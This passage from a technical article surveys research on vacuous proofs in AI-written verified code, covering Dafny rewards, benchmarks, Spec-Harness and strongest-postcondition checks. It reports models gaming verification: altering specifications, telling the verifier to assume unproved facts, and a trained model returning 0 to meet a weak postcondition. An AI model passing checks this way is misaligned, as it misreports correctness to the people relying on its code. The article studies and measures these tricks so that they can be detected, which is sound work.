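*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training reward that penalizes such tricks. A complete proof scores between 2 and 3 points, and a partial proof without tricks scores between 0 and 1. If the model has altered the specification, it scores between −1 and 0, even if the verifier accepts the result. If it has told the verifier to assume something it should have proved, it scores −2 or less, below the −1.5 for submitting nothing. With this reward, the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks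 for which a model wrote verified code rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. The method stops a model from weakening the specification, but it doesn't fix a specification that was too weak to begin with.

### Impossible preconditions and weak postconditions

If no input satisfies the precondition, the code passes verification with any postcondition, because sp(C, false) is "false" for every program C. Requiring a termination proof doesn't help, since "false" also implies wp(C, Q).

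Tolmach and Klaus quote an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark for tools that translate mathematics into Lean. A tool had to translate a deliberately wrong step, which claimed that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable.

A weak postcondition can be just as useless. For example, a sorting routine that always returns an empty list terminates, never crashes, and satisfies "the output is in ascending order".

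Max Tan's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, shows a model learning to exploit such specifications. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems with Dafny specifications. The reward was 1 for a program that verified and 0.1 for one that compiled but failed verification. Programs that altered the specification or used `assume false` received no reward. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

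Some of the specifications were so weak that the model could satisfy them without solving the problem. For the Cowbell Packing problem, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's program returned 0. In another problem, the specification contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model wrote a correct program by calling it, without learning anything about the problem.

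Tan examined the model's answers to only five held-out problems, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. He then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 with reasonably faithful specifications that didn't reveal too much. The average held-out reward on these tasks never rose above 0.247. The filter also removed the easiest tasks, which probably explains part of the difference.

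### Accepted by Dafny, with nothing to prove

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often a whole system for writing verified code produces proofs of this kind. They divide "verified" into three questions, which they call surfaces A, B and C:

- A: Does the verifier accept the program?
- B: Does the program's postcondition refer to the specification?
- C: Does the specification capture what the user wanted?

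Suppose a method should return the largest number in a list. Dafny may accept the method if it has no postcondition, but it fails on B. If its postcondition refers to a condition named `MaxCorrect`, it passes on B. But suppose `MaxCorrect` only requires the result to be at least 0. A method that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 then satisfies it, so the specification fails on C.

To check B automatically, Vempaty and colleagues looked for at least one postcondition that mentions a condition or function from the specification file. They applied this check to a method that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, in which a language model solves a problem in Dafny and a compiler translates the solution into Python. Vempaty's team reran the method with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, with ten attempts at each problem.

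| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny (share of attempts) | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Any postcondition (share of accepted programs) | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Postcondition that refers to the specification (share of accepted programs) | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Dafny accepted 99.1% of all HumanEval attempts. Of the accepted programs, 98.1% had no link to a specification, either because they had no postcondition (94.7%) or because their postcondition didn't refer to the specification (3.4%).

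The 94.7% is the most informative of these figures, because the check for B can wrongly reject or accept a postcondition. It rejects the exact postcondition "r = 2x" if the specification file doesn't define a name for it, and it accepts a named condition that is always true. But if a method has no postcondition, Dafny has no claim about its result to prove. It proves only that the method terminates and avoids errors such as reading past the end of an array, which is roughly what the theorems about the 123 libraries establish.

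The code itself was mostly right. On HumanEval, 92.6% of attempts passed the original tests and 77.4% passed a much larger set. The postconditions are probably missing because the prompt's example method has none. The example instead gives its expected results in `expect` statements, which work like ordinary tests because Dafny assumes them during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues object to reporting the acceptance rate as though it measured correctness, but they don't blame the method for the missing postconditions. They tested only one model, and a prompt that asked for postconditions might have given very different figures.

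Emergence AI also tested its own system, VCG, in which separate AI agents write the specification, the code and the proof. According to *VCG*, about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted failed the check for B in an audit before the system's release. VCG now rejects such components.

Programs that passed that check could still be wrong. On two sets of Rust problems, VCG produced 2,625 programs in which every component was verified and referred to its specification, and 353 of them (13%) failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may be due to the translation from Dafny or the tests themselves. On the larger set, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of those also passed a stricter evaluation that tests the specification, so many programs had working code but an inadequate specification.

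Writing a specification also gives the model another chance to misunderstand the problem. On Python problems, VCG's success rate was 14 to 16 percentage points below that of Opus 4.7 answering directly. Emergence AI attributes the gap mainly to the model misreading the requirements when it wrote specifications, though the model may also have seen some of the problems in training.

### Testing the specification

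We can test a specification much as we test a program, by giving it right and wrong answers and seeing which it accepts. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) did this for Java in *Spec-Harness*. They had six language models and two older tools write preconditions and postconditions for 782 existing methods. The verifier OpenJML accepted 14,936 of the resulting specifications, but 22.7% of these had no postcondition, and another 5.6% came with code that the model had changed.

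Spec-Harness starts from inputs and outputs recorded in runs of the original method. For each pair, it replaces the body of the method with those fixed values. The verifier then tries to prove that the specification accepts the pair, and separately that it rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the pair doesn't count. This produces four scores:

- the share of right outputs that the postcondition accepts
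- the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, such as the right number plus 1
- the share of valid inputs that the precondition accepts
- the share of invalid inputs that it rejects

Scoring the precondition and postcondition separately shows which one needs fixing and whether it is too weak or too strong. For example, one method swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters unchanged. A model's postcondition for it required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so code that turned every lower-case letter into Q would pass. The model's precondition excluded valid inputs such as "+". OpenJML accepted the specification even though the postcondition was too weak and the precondition too strong.

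Only 35.6% of the accepted specifications scored at least 75% on both postcondition tests. Houdini, one of the two older tools, had the most misleading results. It generates candidate conditions from templates, without a language model, and deletes those that the verifier refutes. OpenJML accepted its specifications for 94% of one set of 120 methods, but only 2% of the methods got an adequate postcondition. The verifier treats preconditions as assumptions and never refutes them, so Houdini kept contradictory ones. Among its accepted specifications with a postcondition, 90.7% had a precondition that rejected every valid input. Keeping whatever passed was enough to produce these impossible preconditions, without any training or intent to cheat.

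Misu and colleagues then let coding agents see the scores while they worked. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the Codex agent went from producing verified and adequate specifications for 60% of methods to 75% on one benchmark, and from 25% to 41% on a harder one. Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6, improved from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%. But on the harder benchmark, OpenJML accepted only 45% of Claude Code's specifications, down from 68%, because stronger claims are harder to prove.

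The scores are only approximate. In 67 of 100 cases, Spec-Harness agreed with two human raters on whether a specification was adequate. The outputs counted as correct come from running the existing code, so a high score means that the specification accurately describes what the code does, including any bugs.

Another way to find vacuous proofs requires no example outputs. In *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, Tomb and Joshi look for parts of the program that could be replaced with anything without making the proof fail. If an endless loop comes before the `return`, these parts include all the code after the loop.

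### From a description to a postcondition

Checking whether code does what somebody wanted requires a specification that comes from the request, not from the code. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, tested 24 language models on writing such specifications. They adapted 40 HumanEval problems so that the models could not rely on memorised answers. Each model received a description with a few examples and wrote preconditions and postconditions as Python functions. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with a human-written solution on every test, including tests with wrong outputs.

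The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right on 78% of single attempts, and the best open models on 47%. These models, all now old, did better on preconditions than on postconditions, and did worst when the postcondition needed its own loop or recursion.

None of the models solved a problem about finding the string with the longest "stutter", which the description defined as a repeated *letter*. Two models came close, but their postconditions also counted repeated digits such as "11". A human programmer could easily make the same mistake.

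The tests had to be thorough to find such errors. The hand-written tests already covered every branch of the programs, but automatically generated tests refuted another 32 of Claude's postconditions, or 9.6% of those that had passed. Tests can also catch preconditions that are too strict. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a model wrote a precondition requiring k to be less than the number of distinct elements in a list, although k could also equal that number.

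### Can we do without a specification?

The strongest postcondition may get round these problems, because calculating it doesn't require a specification. It also exposes several of the tricks above. For `while true do skip` it is "false", for the lazy sorting routine it is "the output is an empty list", and for the Cowbell Packing program it is "the result is 0". Anyone who knew what these programs were for would see the problem immediately. For short loop-free programs, this is an easy and useful check on a proof that looks too simple.

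It still depends on a reader who knows what the program should do. For the edited permission check, the sp from "true" is

(role = admin or debug = 1) and access = 1, or role ≠ admin and debug ≠ 1 and access = 0.

The sp describes the code exactly, but only the owner can decide whether debug = 1 should give access. The sp is also almost a copy of the code, so for a program with hundreds of branches, reading it may be no easier than reading the program. A language model could read it instead, but the model's judgment would not be a proof.

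A tool also cannot avoid the decision by using the sp as the specification. It would then check whether sp(C, P) implies sp(C, P), which is true of every program, including faulty ones. This is why FM-Agent derives a function's specification from its callers.

With loops, we usually don't get the exact sp. A tool that relies on an invariant I reports "I and not B", where B is the loop's test, and this may include states that the program can't reach. For example, suppose one loop adds the numbers from 1 to n and a faulty version adds the numbers from 0 to n − 1. The invariant "0 ≤ i ≤ n and s ≥ 0" holds for both, so the tool reports "i = n and s ≥ 0" for both. With better invariants, it would report s = n(n + 1)/2 for the first and s = n(n − 1)/2 for the second, and a reader who knew which total was wanted could tell which loop was correct.

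A weak invariant can also hide runs that never finish. Take Gordon's loop, `while x ≠ 0 do x := x − 2`, and let a be the starting value of x. The exact sp is "x = 0, and a is even and not negative", so a reader could work out that the loop hangs for every other a. With the invariant "true", which holds for every loop, the reported postcondition is just "x = 0".
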